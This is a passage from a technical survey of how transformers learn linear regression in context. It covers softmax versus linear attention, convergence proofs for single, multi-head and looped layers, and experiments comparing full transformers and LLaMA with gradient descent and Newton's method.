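With softmax attention, the prediction is also no longer linear in the query. Halving the query in the opening prompt halves the correct answer from 4 to 2 and untrained linear attention's prediction from 3 to 1.5, but untrained softmax attention's prediction only falls from 1.03 to 0.95.

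Very long Gaussian prompts are an exception, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* shows by completing a square. Let a = Qx_q. Multiplying a Gaussian density with covariance Λ by exp(a·x) shifts it by Λa, up to a constant factor. As the prompt grows, the weighted average of the inputs therefore approaches Λa, and the weighted average of the labels approaches w·ΛQx_q. Linear attention makes the same prediction on an infinitely long prompt if A is the transpose of Q. When the inputs of a long prompt are rescaled, a softmax layer therefore makes the same error as linear attention, estimating the task vector as c²w instead of w.

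### Inputs from a fixed list

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) avoids the difficult averages by restricting each input to one of K perpendicular unit vectors. The labels are noiseless, each prompt has a new task vector, and prompts are long enough to contain every input vector many times. The correct answer is then the label of any example whose input equals the query. Training keeps the value weight fixed at 1, starts Q at zero, and uses gradient descent on the population loss with steps of finite size.

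At the start of training, all examples have equal weight. With K = 100 equally common vectors, the examples that match the query have 1% of the total weight, and the mean squared error is 0.99 for task vectors with variance 1. If training raises the score of the matching examples to a and leaves the others at zero, the matching examples' share of the weight is e^a/(e^a + 99). This share reaches one half at a = log 99, or about 4.6, where the error is 0.25. At a = 7, the share is 92% and the error is 0.007.

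The proof divides this growth into two phases. In the first, the score climbs to about log K. The initial gradient is only of order 1/K², because a given vector is the query in one prompt out of K and its matching examples hold 1/K of the weight. This phase takes at most about K² log K/η steps, up to a constant factor, where η is the learning rate. In the second phase, the share approaches 1, and bringing the loss within ε of its minimum takes up to about

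K log(K/√ε) / (εη)

more steps. This bound grows roughly as 1/ε, whereas the excess loss of the linear layer eventually shrinks exponentially. The minimum itself is not quite zero, because a prompt occasionally contains no example with the query's vector.

Training goes through more phases if one vector is much more common than the rest. Suppose it makes up a constant fraction of all inputs, while each of the others has a probability of about 1/K. Queries with the common vector need only the final phase, since their matching examples already hold much of the weight. For a query with a rare vector, the scores change as follows:

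| Phase | Score of examples with the common vector | Score of matching examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls to about −½ log K | stays near 0 |
| 2 | changes little | rises to ½ log K |
| 3 | changes little | rises to log K |
| 4 | changes little | rises further until the error converges |

Examples with the common vector initially hold a large share of the attention weight and contribute most to the gradient, so training first reduces their weight. Once that weight has fallen by a factor of about √K, raising the score of the matching examples reduces the loss just as fast as lowering that weight further, and training then mainly raises the matching examples' score.

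The trained layer works for any task vector w, including ones that could not have appeared in training, because copying a matching label doesn't depend on w. But the layer only looks up labels, and doesn't combine examples to predict the label of an input that isn't in the prompt. With Gaussian inputs, no example matches the query exactly.

### Several heads and Gaussian inputs

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, return to Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions. The labels are noisy, and each label is now a list of numbers, each depending on its own block of input coordinates. In four dimensions, for example, the first number might depend on the first two coordinates and the second on the last two. Predicting each number counts as one task, and the layer has at least as many heads as tasks. The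 theory assumes that N and d are both large and stay in a fixed ratio.

The keys, queries, values and output weights all train separately, but the starting matrices must already align with the task blocks. For each task, one head must start with an output weight larger than the other heads' by a fixed proportion.

Chen and colleagues divide training into a warm-up, an emergence phase and a convergence phase. During the warm-up, the loss hardly changes, but the leading head for each task extends its lead. Its larger output weight speeds up the growth of its keys and queries, which in turn speeds up the growth of its output weight. Halving the starting size of both the keys and queries makes this phase four times as long. The leading head then grows abruptly and the loss drops. At the end, one head dominates each task and the others contribute negligibly to it. Chen and colleagues' guarantee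 covers training times up to an exponentially large limit, a limit they attribute to their method of controlling approximation errors.

#### How good the trained layer is

For a single task and a single head, their formula gives an error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

1 / (1 + α/(e(1 + ρ))),

where α = N/d, e is 2.718…, and the labels would have variance 1 without noise. The linear layer's error with unlimited training data is the same except that e is replaced by 1. A softmax head therefore needs 2.7 times as many examples as linear attention to reach the same error. With N = 2d and no noise, its error is 0.58, compared with 0.33.

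The factor e comes from a trade-off in the size of the scores. If the examples' scores for a given query have variance b, the sum of the squared softmax weights is about e^b/N. Large scores therefore concentrate the weight on a few examples, which averages out less of the random variation. Small scores make the weights nearly equal, which leaves a weak signal, and the output weight must then amplify the random variation along with it. The resulting variance is proportional to e^b/b, and gradient flow reaches the minimum of this expression, which is e, at b = 1.

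At b = 1, the weights average the labels about as effectively as equal weights on N/e examples would. The solution of Huang, Cheng and Liang instead puts nearly all the weight on the examples that match the query. Chen and colleagues show that concentrating the weight this way is not optimal in their setting, where the labels are noisy and no example exactly matches the query.

Several heads help when there are several tasks. With four equal tasks, four heads, N = 2d and no noise, the formulas give a normalised error of 0.25 for the trained layer and 0.58 for the best single head. Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error, 0.14 in this example, for layers whose heads are equally strong and overlap equally with one another. When the number of heads equals the number of tasks, the trained layer's error is always within a factor of about e of this bound.

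That comparison is only with other softmax layers, not with the best possible method. Least squares would make no error in the example. If the labels are mostly noise, however, the trained layer's error is also within a factor of about e of the Bayes-optimal error.

Even for a single task, a second head could remove the factor e. Subtracting the outputs of two heads with small scores of opposite sign cancels the equal parts of their attention weights and leaves a part proportional to the scores, as in linear attention. The variance is then proportional to sinh(b)/b, which approaches 1 as b goes to zero. Training from the starting weights used by Chen and colleagues doesn't reach this arrangement, because one head ends up performing the task alone.

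### Faster training of several softmax layers

Both of these results concern a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) proves convergence for softmax networks of any depth, with all layers trained at once. However, the network learns in its weights one fixed linear map from inputs to targets, and the tokens contain no labels, so the result does not apply to in-context learning.

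With unlimited data, each layer acts on its tokens as a linear map. The paper rewrites the weights in coordinates that depend on the covariance of the tokens entering each layer. In these coordinates, the loss is the squared distance between a fixed target matrix and a sum of matrix products, one for each layer. Gradient descent in the new coordinates amounts to preconditioned gradient descent on the original weights. This preconditioner changes the network's training, unlike the matrix A, which changes the step that the trained layer imitates within a prompt.

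The theorem covers Hera-PSD, a version that keeps each of these products positive semidefinite. From small random weights, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of training steps until it reaches about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound does not get worse with depth. The theorem requires the target matrix, which is the correction the network must add to its inputs, to be symmetric and positive definite. A simpler version, Hera, has no guarantee but did better in a forecasting experiment, where its test error was 98.1% lower than that of AdamW, a standard optimiser, after the same number of steps. Hera-PSD's test error was 87.7% lower than AdamW's.

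The assumptions of these results differ from those of the linear theorem in several ways:

| | Linear layer (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) | Huang, Cheng and Liang | Chen and colleagues | *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gaussian, any Λ | K perpendicular vectors | Gaussian, Λ = I | Gaussian, any Λ |
| Labels | noiseless | noiseless | noisy | noisy |
| Task | new in each prompt | new in each prompt | new in each prompt | fixed |
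| Training data | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | n examples |
| Layers | one | one | one, several heads | any number |
| Weights | merged keys and queries | merged, value weight fixed | all separate, special start | merged, in new coordinates |

### Two steps by hand

With linear attention, the effect of depth is easy to follow, because each layer works on the part of the labels that the earlier layers left unexplained. On the opening prompt with A = I, the first layer reaches v = (1, 0) and leaves the labels 1, −1 and 0. The second layer averages the products of these leftovers with the inputs:

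[1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 0·(1, 1)] / 3 = (1/3, −1/3).

Adding this to v gives (4/3, −1/3) and leaves the labels 2/3, −2/3 and 0. Every further layer shrinks the leftovers by another third.

| Layers | Prediction (correct answer 4) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 3.97 | 0.0007 |

The rate depends on S, the average of x_i x_iᵀ. After L steps, the remaining error w − v is (I − S)^L w. In this prompt, S has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and 1/3 along (1, −1). The first step therefore removes all the error along (1, 1), while each step removes only a third of what remains along (1, −1).

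Layers with different step sizes can do better. If the first layer uses A = I and the second uses A = 3I, the second step is three times as long as it would be with A = I and ends at (2, −1). Two layers then solve this prompt exactly, though the same step sizes would not suit every other prompt.

### Several layers with separate weights

Ahn and colleagues prove that, for any L, L layers of the reduced form carry out exactly L gradient steps on the prompt's least-squares loss. Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ, which preconditions step ℓ. As with one layer, this follows from the layers' arithmetic and holds even for untrained matrices.

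Their main theorem for L layers describes which matrices training might end at. They assume that the inputs have covariance Λ and the task vectors have covariance Λ⁻¹. They prove that the gradient of the population loss can be arbitrarily close to zero when every A_ℓ is a multiple of Λ⁻¹. At such a setting, the layers take L steps that correct for unequal input variances.

The proof starts inside the family and builds a path that stays in it. Because of the symmetry of the prompts, the loss falls along this path at least as fast as it would under gradient flow. The loss can't fall below zero, so the gradient must eventually become arbitrarily small.

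The theorem does not show that training reaches these points. A point with zero gradient may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Ahn and colleagues also note that the family might contain points with arbitrarily small gradients but none with a gradient of exactly zero. For two layers with symmetric matrices and Λ = I, they prove that some pair of diagonal matrices is a global minimum, but not that training reaches it. In their experiments, a three-layer network ended training near the predicted form, with a loss close to zero.

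### Looped transformers

Convergence proofs become possible when all layers share the same matrix A. This design is called a looped transformer because the prompt passes through one layer L times. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that, for long enough prompts, the best A is close to Λ⁻¹. They also prove that, for Λ = I, gradient flow on A reduces the loss to a small level that depends on the prompt length.

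The proof again uses a lower bound on the gradient, but a weaker one than for a single layer. As long as the loss is not too small,

|∇loss|² ≥ (1/16) · loss^((2L − 1)/L).

For L = 1 the exponent is 1, and convergence is exponential. For L = 2 it is 3/2, and the guaranteed decrease follows a power law. A one-dimensional example with infinitely long prompts shows why. The loss is (1 − a)^(2L), which becomes flatter near a = 1 as L grows. Starting from a = 0, gradient flow brings the loss to e^(−4t) for one layer and 1/(1 + 8t)² for two. The loss reaches 0.0001 at t = 2.3 with one layer and at t = 12.4 with two. In experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues likewise found that A converged more slowly with more loops.

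The theory's main weakness is that it requires very long prompts. The result about the best A assumes that √N is at least 8Ld²4^L, which for two loops in ten dimensions means more than 650 million examples. In experiments, training also worked when the number of examples was close to or below the dimension. One layer looped L times had roughly the same loss as L layers with separate weights, and the loss fell as L increased.

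Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that the loss guaranteed by this theorem is no better than what a single gradient step achieves. They prove a sharper bound. If N exceeds d by logarithmic factors and L grows in proportion to log d, gradient flow can bring the loss down to about

(L² d log²d / N)^L,

up to constants. For one layer, the loss per dimension shrinks only in proportion to d/N. Their result therefore shows that loops can lower the error after training, and not just in hand-picked weights.

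#### Rescaled inputs

Repeated steps can also repair some of the damage from a covariate shift. If A = I and all inputs are c times larger than in training, each step on a long prompt multiplies the remaining error by 1 − c². The normalised error after L steps is then (1 − c²)^(2L):

| c | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
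| 2 | 9 | 81 | 59,049 |

More layers reduce the error as long as c² is below 2. Above 2, every step overshoots and increases the error. Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem about shifted inputs has the same limit, since it requires the test covariance to stay below twice the training covariance in every direction. Within this range, their trained models kept improving with more loops at test time, even when training had used only two.

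#### Steps in generated text

The repetition can also come from running one layer several times. Huang, Wang and Lee train a single linear attention layer that outputs its current estimate of w as a new token, takes it back as input, and improves it. About log d steps are enough to recover w almost exactly, whereas without the intermediate tokens the layer can do no better than one gradient step. They prove that gradient flow learns this procedure. Training is easier because the training data contain the correct result of every intermediate step. The proof also fixes one weight and initializes the others away from zero.

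Looping also helps in classification. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains looped transformers of 5, 10 and 20 layers to estimate the direction of a 20-dimensional task vector from 60 examples. The deeper models reached a lower loss and, unlike in the regression experiments, converged faster.

### A step that rotates

One drawback of sharing weights is that all layers must use the same step size. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) found that the best shared matrix A can partly compensate for this by rotating each step. The proof covers two layers, two-dimensional inputs and Λ = I. With up to 14 examples per prompt, the best A is a multiple of the identity. With 15 or more, it also contains a rotation, and there are two equally good solutions that rotate in opposite directions.

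The opening prompt shows how a rotation can help. Two layers solved it exactly with the step sizes 1 and 3, which a looped layer cannot use. But consider the shared matrix

```
A  =   1.500   0.866
      -0.866   1.500
```

which turns every step by 30 degrees and makes it 1.73 times as long. The first step leads from zero to Aβ = (1.5, −0.866). There, the negative gradient β − Sv is (0.289, 0.077), and multiplying it by A gives (0.5, −0.134). The sum of the two steps is (2, −1), the exact task vector.

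A single matrix has to serve all prompts, so the best rotation is much smaller than this. By Ott's formulas, it is about 8 degrees for 30 examples and 5 degrees for 100. For long prompts, I calculate from Ott's loss formula that the rotation lowers the error by only about 4%, while two separate step sizes would lower it by about 39%.

Gatmiry and colleagues do not encounter these solutions because their loss formula applies to symmetric matrices. Gradient flow can also fail to reach them. If A starts as a multiple of the identity, the symmetry of the prompts keeps it a multiple of the identity, and with 15 or more examples the flow ends at a saddle point with slightly more error than the best A. In numerical experiments with six layers and five dimensions, Ott found rotations with 10 or more examples. Preliminary checks suggest that the rotations disappear when the layers' other weights are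 also trained.

### How much depth can help

The value of depth depends on what limits a single layer. If every prompt has the same input covariance, the limit is the length of the prompt. With Λ = I, noiseless labels and a separate step size for each layer, the normalised error is the average over prompts of

(1/d) tr[(I − a_1 S)² ⋯ (I − a_L S)²],

where a_ℓ is the step size of layer ℓ. For large d, the eigenvalues of S follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the best step sizes give an error of

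1 / (1 + α + α² + … + α^L), with α = N/d.

With one layer (L = 1), the error is 1/(1 + α), the same as the reduced layer's. If N is larger than d, each additional layer eventually divides the error by about α. If N is smaller than d, the error levels off at 1 − N/d, which is also the error of least squares.

Depth and prompt length can therefore partly substitute for each other. At N = 2d, one layer has an error of 0.33 and five layers have an error of 0.016. A single layer would need N = 62d to reach that error.

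If the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, even an endless prompt leaves a single layer with an error. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed variances, that error was 1/3. With L layers and the best separate step sizes, it becomes

2 / ((L + 1)(L + 2)).

One layer estimates a coordinate of w exactly only if the input variance of that coordinate is 3. Two layers, with step sizes 1/2 and 1/6, estimate it exactly when the variance is 2 or 6, and their error is 1/6.

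| Layers | Fixed covariance, N = 2d, separate steps | Fixed covariance, N = 2d, shared step | Changing covariance, endless prompts, separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In the last column, extra layers are the only remedy, and they work slowly. An error below 0.01 takes 13 layers.

Depth can also compensate for narrow layers, but only if each layer has its own weights. In the earlier example with rank 5 and 20 dimensions, four such layers can cover all 20 directions, five per layer, while a looped layer covers the same five directions on every pass.

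These errors are the lowest that any weights can achieve. For layers with shared weights, the convergence theorems show that training can come close to them when prompts are long enough. The only result so far for layers with separate weights is from Ahn and colleagues and concerns points where the gradient is nearly zero.

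## Experiments that test the theory on full transformers

In experiments so far, full transformers have agreed with the theory much more on how prediction errors change with the dimension and on the general pattern of those errors than on their exact values.

### GPT-2 models on rescaled inputs

After proving their convergence theorem, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2-type transformers with 12 layers, 8 softmax heads per layer and 20-dimensional inputs. They trained separate models on prompts with 40, 70 and 100 examples, using 500,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. They trained some models only on inputs with variance 1 in every direction, and others on inputs whose variances were drawn anew for each prompt from an exponential distribution. Unlike in the theory, inputs and labels were separate tokens, and the loss averaged the errors at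 every position in the prompt instead of using only the final query.

The researchers then tested the models on prompts with random variances, after multiplying the covariance matrix by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by only 1, 2 or 3. For comparison, the table gives the normalised errors that follow from the linear layer's formulas when training and test prompts are infinitely long.

| Covariance factor | Linear layer, fixed variances in training | Linear layer, random variances in training | GPT-2, fixed variances in training | GPT-2, random variances in training |
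|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | 81 | 6.3 | fails | does better |
| 9 | 451 | 43 | fails | does better, but worse than least squares |

The transformers resemble the linear layer only qualitatively. Both fail when the inputs become large enough, but the transformers do far better under moderate shifts. With a covariance factor of 1, a linear layer trained on fixed variances does three times worse than always predicting zero, while the corresponding GPT-2 model succeeds. With tripled inputs and 40 examples, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.58, compared with 42 for the linear layer.

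Random variances in training help the transformer more than the linear layer. The linear layer still has to use one matrix for every prompt, whereas the transformer can in principle adapt its correction to the examples. It does not match least squares at the largest scale, which suggests that it learned a correction for the range of variances seen in training rather than one that works at every scale.

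### Prompts longer than those in training

In the same experiments, the GPT-2 models' error rose sharply when a test prompt contained more examples than the training prompts, whether the variances were fixed or random. The linear theory does not predict this failure, since the linear layer's error falls in the same situation.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings. GPT-2 adds a trained vector to each token to mark its position, and training updates the vector for a position only when a prompt reaches that far. A model trained on prompts of 40 examples therefore still has random vectors at all later positions. The reduced layer has no positional encodings, so it can't fail this way. The researchers cite concurrent work by Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal, which found that removing the encodings improves performance on longer prompts.

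This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The spike was smaller on test prompts with higher variance, and Zhang and colleagues do not know why. Whatever causes the spike, the theorem's result that longer test prompts help does not carry over to a transformer with trained positional encodings.

### Where the error peaks

The theory of finite training sets predicts an error peak when the number of prompts, n, is close to d², the approximate number of trained weights. Lu and colleagues looked for this peak in several architectures. Each prompt had its own task, as many examples as there were dimensions, and a small amount of label noise. They trained every model on a fixed set of prompts, typically for 10,000 passes, and plotted the errors for 20, 40 and 80 dimensions.

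In all these architectures, the error on new prompts rose to a peak and then fell. To find how the peak's position depends on d, the researchers located the number of prompts at which a model can no longer fit its training set. They identified this threshold by a sudden increase in the training error, and in its variation between runs, after a fixed number of steps. They then fitted a power of d to the thresholds.

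| Architecture | Fitted power of d | Growth when d doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 4.0 times |
| Linear attention with separate keys, queries and values | 1.87 | 3.7 times |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 | 3.2 times |
| Two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers | 2.13 | 4.4 times |
| Three such blocks | 2.08 | 4.2 times |

For the full linear layer, the peak was also very close to n = d² when d was large, which confirms the predicted position as well as the scaling. The measured errors deviated from the theory near the peak, and Lu and colleagues suggest that numerical problems may be the cause.

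The result for the softmax models confirms an approximate scaling, but it is a fairly weak test of the theory's account of attention. Lu and colleagues used key, query and value matrices of size (d + 1) × (d + 1) and feed-forward layers with d + 1 hidden units, so each block has about 5(d + 1)² weights. Any model whose capacity to fit data grows in proportion to its number of weights would have a threshold that grows roughly as d², whatever it computes internally. A more demanding test would set the model's width independently of the input dimension.

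The softmax-only exponent, 1.66, is noticeably below 2. The extra row for the labels explains part of the difference, but it lowers the expected exponent only to about 1.95 between d = 20 and d = 80. Slow training could also shift the measured thresholds, since a model that has not finished training may seem unable to fit its data.

### How many tasks the transformer needs

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, k, for the two-block softmax model. Each prompt had d examples, where d is the dimension, and the model trained on 10d² prompts. They measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. The gaps for d = 20, 40 and 80 roughly coincided when plotted against k/d, which supports the prediction that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the dimension.

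However, the softmax model's gap between error on training tasks and error on new ones approached zero below k = d, earlier than the linear layer's does. For the same prompt length, noise and number of prompts, the theory's formulas give the linear layer an error of 0.44 on training tasks and 0.72 on new ones at k = d. This gap of 0.29 falls to about 0.03 only at k = 10d. The sharp transition at k = d applies to endless prompts, so the softmax model does better than the predictions for both finite and endless prompts.

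Lu and colleagues suggest that the more powerful architecture uses its tasks more efficiently. A small gap does not prove this, because a model that predicts badly on both sets of tasks also has a small gap. The result contrasts with the threshold of about 2,000 tasks per dimension that Raventós and colleagues found, although they used larger models, fresh prompts and a different criterion. The number of tasks a transformer needs therefore seems to scale with d, but the theory does not give the constant of proportionality.

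### Predicting which test tasks are hard

Letey and colleagues tested whether their measure of misalignment also applies to a transformer with two layers of softmax attention and feed-forward layers when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. They used 20-dimensional inputs, 40 examples per prompt and 1,600 training prompts. The variances of the training tasks decreased across directions as a power law with exponent 0.9. The test tasks followed steeper or flatter power laws, or varied in only a few directions.

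They compared four measures by their Spearman correlation with the model's errors, which is 1 if a measure ranks the test distributions in the same order as the errors. Each value is an average over several choices of the number of training tasks.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with the error |
|---|---|
| Full misalignment measure, tr(C_test K) | 0.99 |
| Simpler measure that also allows for limited data | 0.98 |
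| tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) | 0.96 |
| Inverse of centred kernel alignment | 0.39 |

Centred kernel alignment measures how similar two covariance matrices are, and it is highest when they are the same. It is a poor guide to test error here because error is often lowest on test tasks that lie entirely along the strongest training direction, rather than on tasks with the same distribution as in training. The theory predicts this pattern for the linear layer, and the result suggests that it also holds for softmax transformers.

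The test confirms the ordering of the errors but not the formula for them, because Spearman correlation ignores their size. The transformer's errors could all be half the predicted ones without lowering the correlation. The advantage over the simplest inverse measure, 0.99 against 0.96, is also small. All the test distributions had the same principal directions as the training distribution, so the experiment did not examine the effect of rotating those directions.

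### Do linear transformers train like full ones?

Other experiments compare the training process instead of the final errors. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, trained a three-layer linear transformer on five-dimensional regression with 20 examples per prompt. They observed all of the features they looked for, which earlier studies had found in full transformers.

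A familiar feature of transformer training is that Adam reduces the loss much faster than stochastic gradient descent. Another is heavy-tailed gradient noise, where random batches occasionally produce gradients far larger than would be expected under a Gaussian distribution. The curvature of the loss was also more uneven under stochastic gradient descent. In full transformers, the ratio of its largest value to its median was 1.4 to 3.5 times as high as under Adam. In three versions of the regression problem, the ratio was 1.6 to 9.6 times as high, although the largest figure had a standard deviation of 13.3.

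Because the model is small, Ahn and colleagues could change one condition at a time. Giving the inputs heavier tails did the same to the gradient noise and slowed both optimisers. Adam's relative lead was about the same with light-tailed inputs, which suggests that heavy-tailed noise is not the only reason for its advantage. Increasing the number of layers from two to eight widened the lead.

These results confirm qualitative patterns and support the use of linear attention as a small test case for optimisers. However, the convergence theorems describe gradient flow, while Adam takes a different path and trains these networks much faster. Their formulas for waiting times and plateaus therefore don't provide estimates for a transformer trained with Adam.

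### Deep transformers and Newton's method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent improves from step to step. If each layer performed one gradient step, as in the construction for stacked linear attention, the two rates would be the same.

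They compared the transformer with an iterative form of Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of S, the matrix that least squares has to invert. It starts with a rough guess M and repeats the update

M ← 2M − MSM.

Each update squares the remaining error, I − MS. If M starts as a multiple of the identity, the initial prediction is the same as after one gradient step. After k updates, Newton's method then makes the same prediction as gradient descent with that step size after 2ᵏ steps. For the opening prompt, where one gradient step predicts 3 and the correct answer is 4, the two methods continue as follows.

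| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 3.998 |

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer on 20-dimensional noiseless regression with up to 40 examples, following the procedure of Garg and colleagues. They froze the network and retrained only the final readout to get a prediction from each layer. They then matched each layer to the number of steps at which an algorithm made errors closest to that layer's.

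From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three multiply it by eight. The matching number of gradient steps did grow exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers changed the predictions little because they were already close to those of least squares.

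#### Inputs with very unequal variances

In a second experiment, half of the input directions had a variance of 100 and the other half had a variance of 1, and the directions were rotated at random for every prompt. The transformer's performance closely matched that of 21 Newton iterations, the same number as with equal variances, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. No fixed matrix A can correct for these variances, because the directions change from prompt to prompt.

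Gradient descent is a weak baseline in this comparison because it uses a fixed step size. On infinitely long prompts, two steps of sizes 1/100 and 1 would solve the problem exactly, since the covariance has only two distinct eigenvalues. With 40 examples, the eigenvalues of S spread out around those two values, so the two steps no longer give an exact solution. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a dozen equal gradient steps than against a dozen steps with well-chosen sizes.

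The final errors lead to a similar conclusion. With 2d examples, the large-d formula for stacked linear attention gives an error of 0.0001 for 12 layers with the best step sizes. Garg and colleagues' transformer reached 0.0006, so the final error at this length can't distinguish the two explanations. With only d examples, the transformer reached 0.02, which is lower than the 0.077 that the formula gives for 12 layers.

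#### What the match establishes

Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss. They do not claim that it runs this particular form of Newton's method. Its layers also matched BFGS, another fast second-order algorithm, at a steady rate. Their evidence comes from predictions, and they did not trace the computation in the weights.

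A transformer with k + 8 layers and a hidden size proportional to d can provably perform k Newton iterations. The proof constructs the weights by hand, for attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax and has access to the whole prompt. It does not show that training finds these weights. In experiments with one head per layer, models with a hidden size of 32 or 64 could match least squares in 20 dimensions, but smaller ones could not.

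A transformer can reach Newton-like speed without softmax attention while still using a form of gradient descent. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, which found that a variant of gradient descent can also reach second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. One way to gain speed is to let each layer change the inputs as well as the labels. In a deeper network, the rows of W_PV that do not affect a single layer's prediction can make this change. For example, a layer could replace every input x, including the query, with (I − S/2)x. On the opening prompt, this changes the eigenvalues of S from 1 and 1/3 to 0.25 and 0.23. Because the new eigenvalues are almost equal, one further gradient step of suitable length nearly solves the problem.

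After such a change, the new S is a cubic polynomial in the old one, so repeating the change makes the degree grow exponentially with depth. If the inputs stay fixed, the degree grows by only one per layer. The findings of Fu and colleagues are therefore evidence against the simplest account, in which each layer performs one ordinary gradient step, but not against linear attention as a model of the mechanism.

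### Do pretrained language models learn by gradient descent?

All of these transformers were trained on regression prompts. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the broader claim that ordinary language models, trained on text, use the examples in a prompt to carry out a kind of implicit fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) dispute this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They point out that even if some weights can make a transformer imitate gradient descent, natural pretraining may not produce such weights.

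#### The experiments on LLaMA

Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on four text classification datasets. They either put one to eight labelled examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. They compared the accuracy of the two versions, the overlap between their ten most likely next tokens, and the probabilities of the shared tokens. They also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, where the construction of von Oswald and colleagues suggests an implicit model might be.

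In-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly in all three comparisons. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order produced more similar outputs than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. The fine-tuned model classified 36% to 49% of cases correctly with eight examples, depending on the dataset, and 65% to 75% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning with a few examples.

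Shen and colleagues suggest that the language model may recognise a familiar task from the examples and then rely on what it learned in training, much as the list predictor does in the regression experiments.

These results are good evidence against the claim that in-context learning in LLaMA amounts to fine-tuning the model. They bear less directly on the linear theory. The experiments involved fine-tuning a value matrix for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the theory's gradient step changes only the vector v, not the network's weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models and call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

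#### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' second argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt, while ordinary gradient descent is not, because it averages over all the examples. They measured this sensitivity by putting eight examples in ten different orders. LLaMA's output probabilities varied more across orders when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can also depend on order.

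This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not a similar computation under a language model's causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. On the opening prompt, two layers of linear attention with A = I predict 3.33 without the mask. With the mask and the examples in their original order, the first layer leaves the labels 4/3, −2/3 and 0, and the second layer raises the prediction to 3.89. If the last two examples are swapped, the prediction is 3.11. The weights still describe two gradient steps, but each example's leftover label depends on which examples came before it.

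#### The weights of real models

Shen and colleagues also point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction uses very sparse matrices. At the size of LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, while real models have far fewer entries near zero. This comparison is not decisive, because sparsity depends on the coordinates. Rotating all token vectors and adjusting the weights to match would make the matrices dense without changing any predictions.

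They also observe that the in-context accuracy of GPT-J, another language model, changed little during a period of training in which its weights kept changing. They take this as evidence that no single set of weights can explain in-context learning. The theory does not require a single set, since even the reduced layer makes the same predictions for many pairs of c and B.

Their objection to the training data is stronger. The theory covers models trained and tested on prompts that always consist of input-label pairs from the same family of tasks. Text contains no such uniform prompts, and the theorems do not show what gradient descent learns from it. More recent behavioural tests do not establish the mechanism either. Akata and colleagues, for example, compared only the outputs of language models and Gaussian-process regression, and different internal computations can produce the same outputs.

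### Linear attention in language models

Some large language models now use linear attention, and *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites Kimi Linear and MiniMax-01 as examples. The main attraction is that it takes less computation. Softmax attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. With linear attention, as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) explains, a model can add up the products of keys and values once and use the same sum for every query, so the work grows only in proportion to the length.

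In the regression test, this sum is the running total of y_i x_i, which becomes β after division by N. Plain addition has drawbacks for a language model because old information never fades and new terms are added without adjusting for what the layer has already stored. Gating and the delta rule address these problems.

#### Gating

In the gated layer of Qin and colleagues, a fixed forgetting factor g fades out old examples. This helps when the task drifts but has a cost if the task stays the same. However long the prompt, the layer is then no more accurate than a plain one with

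(1 + g)/(1 − g)

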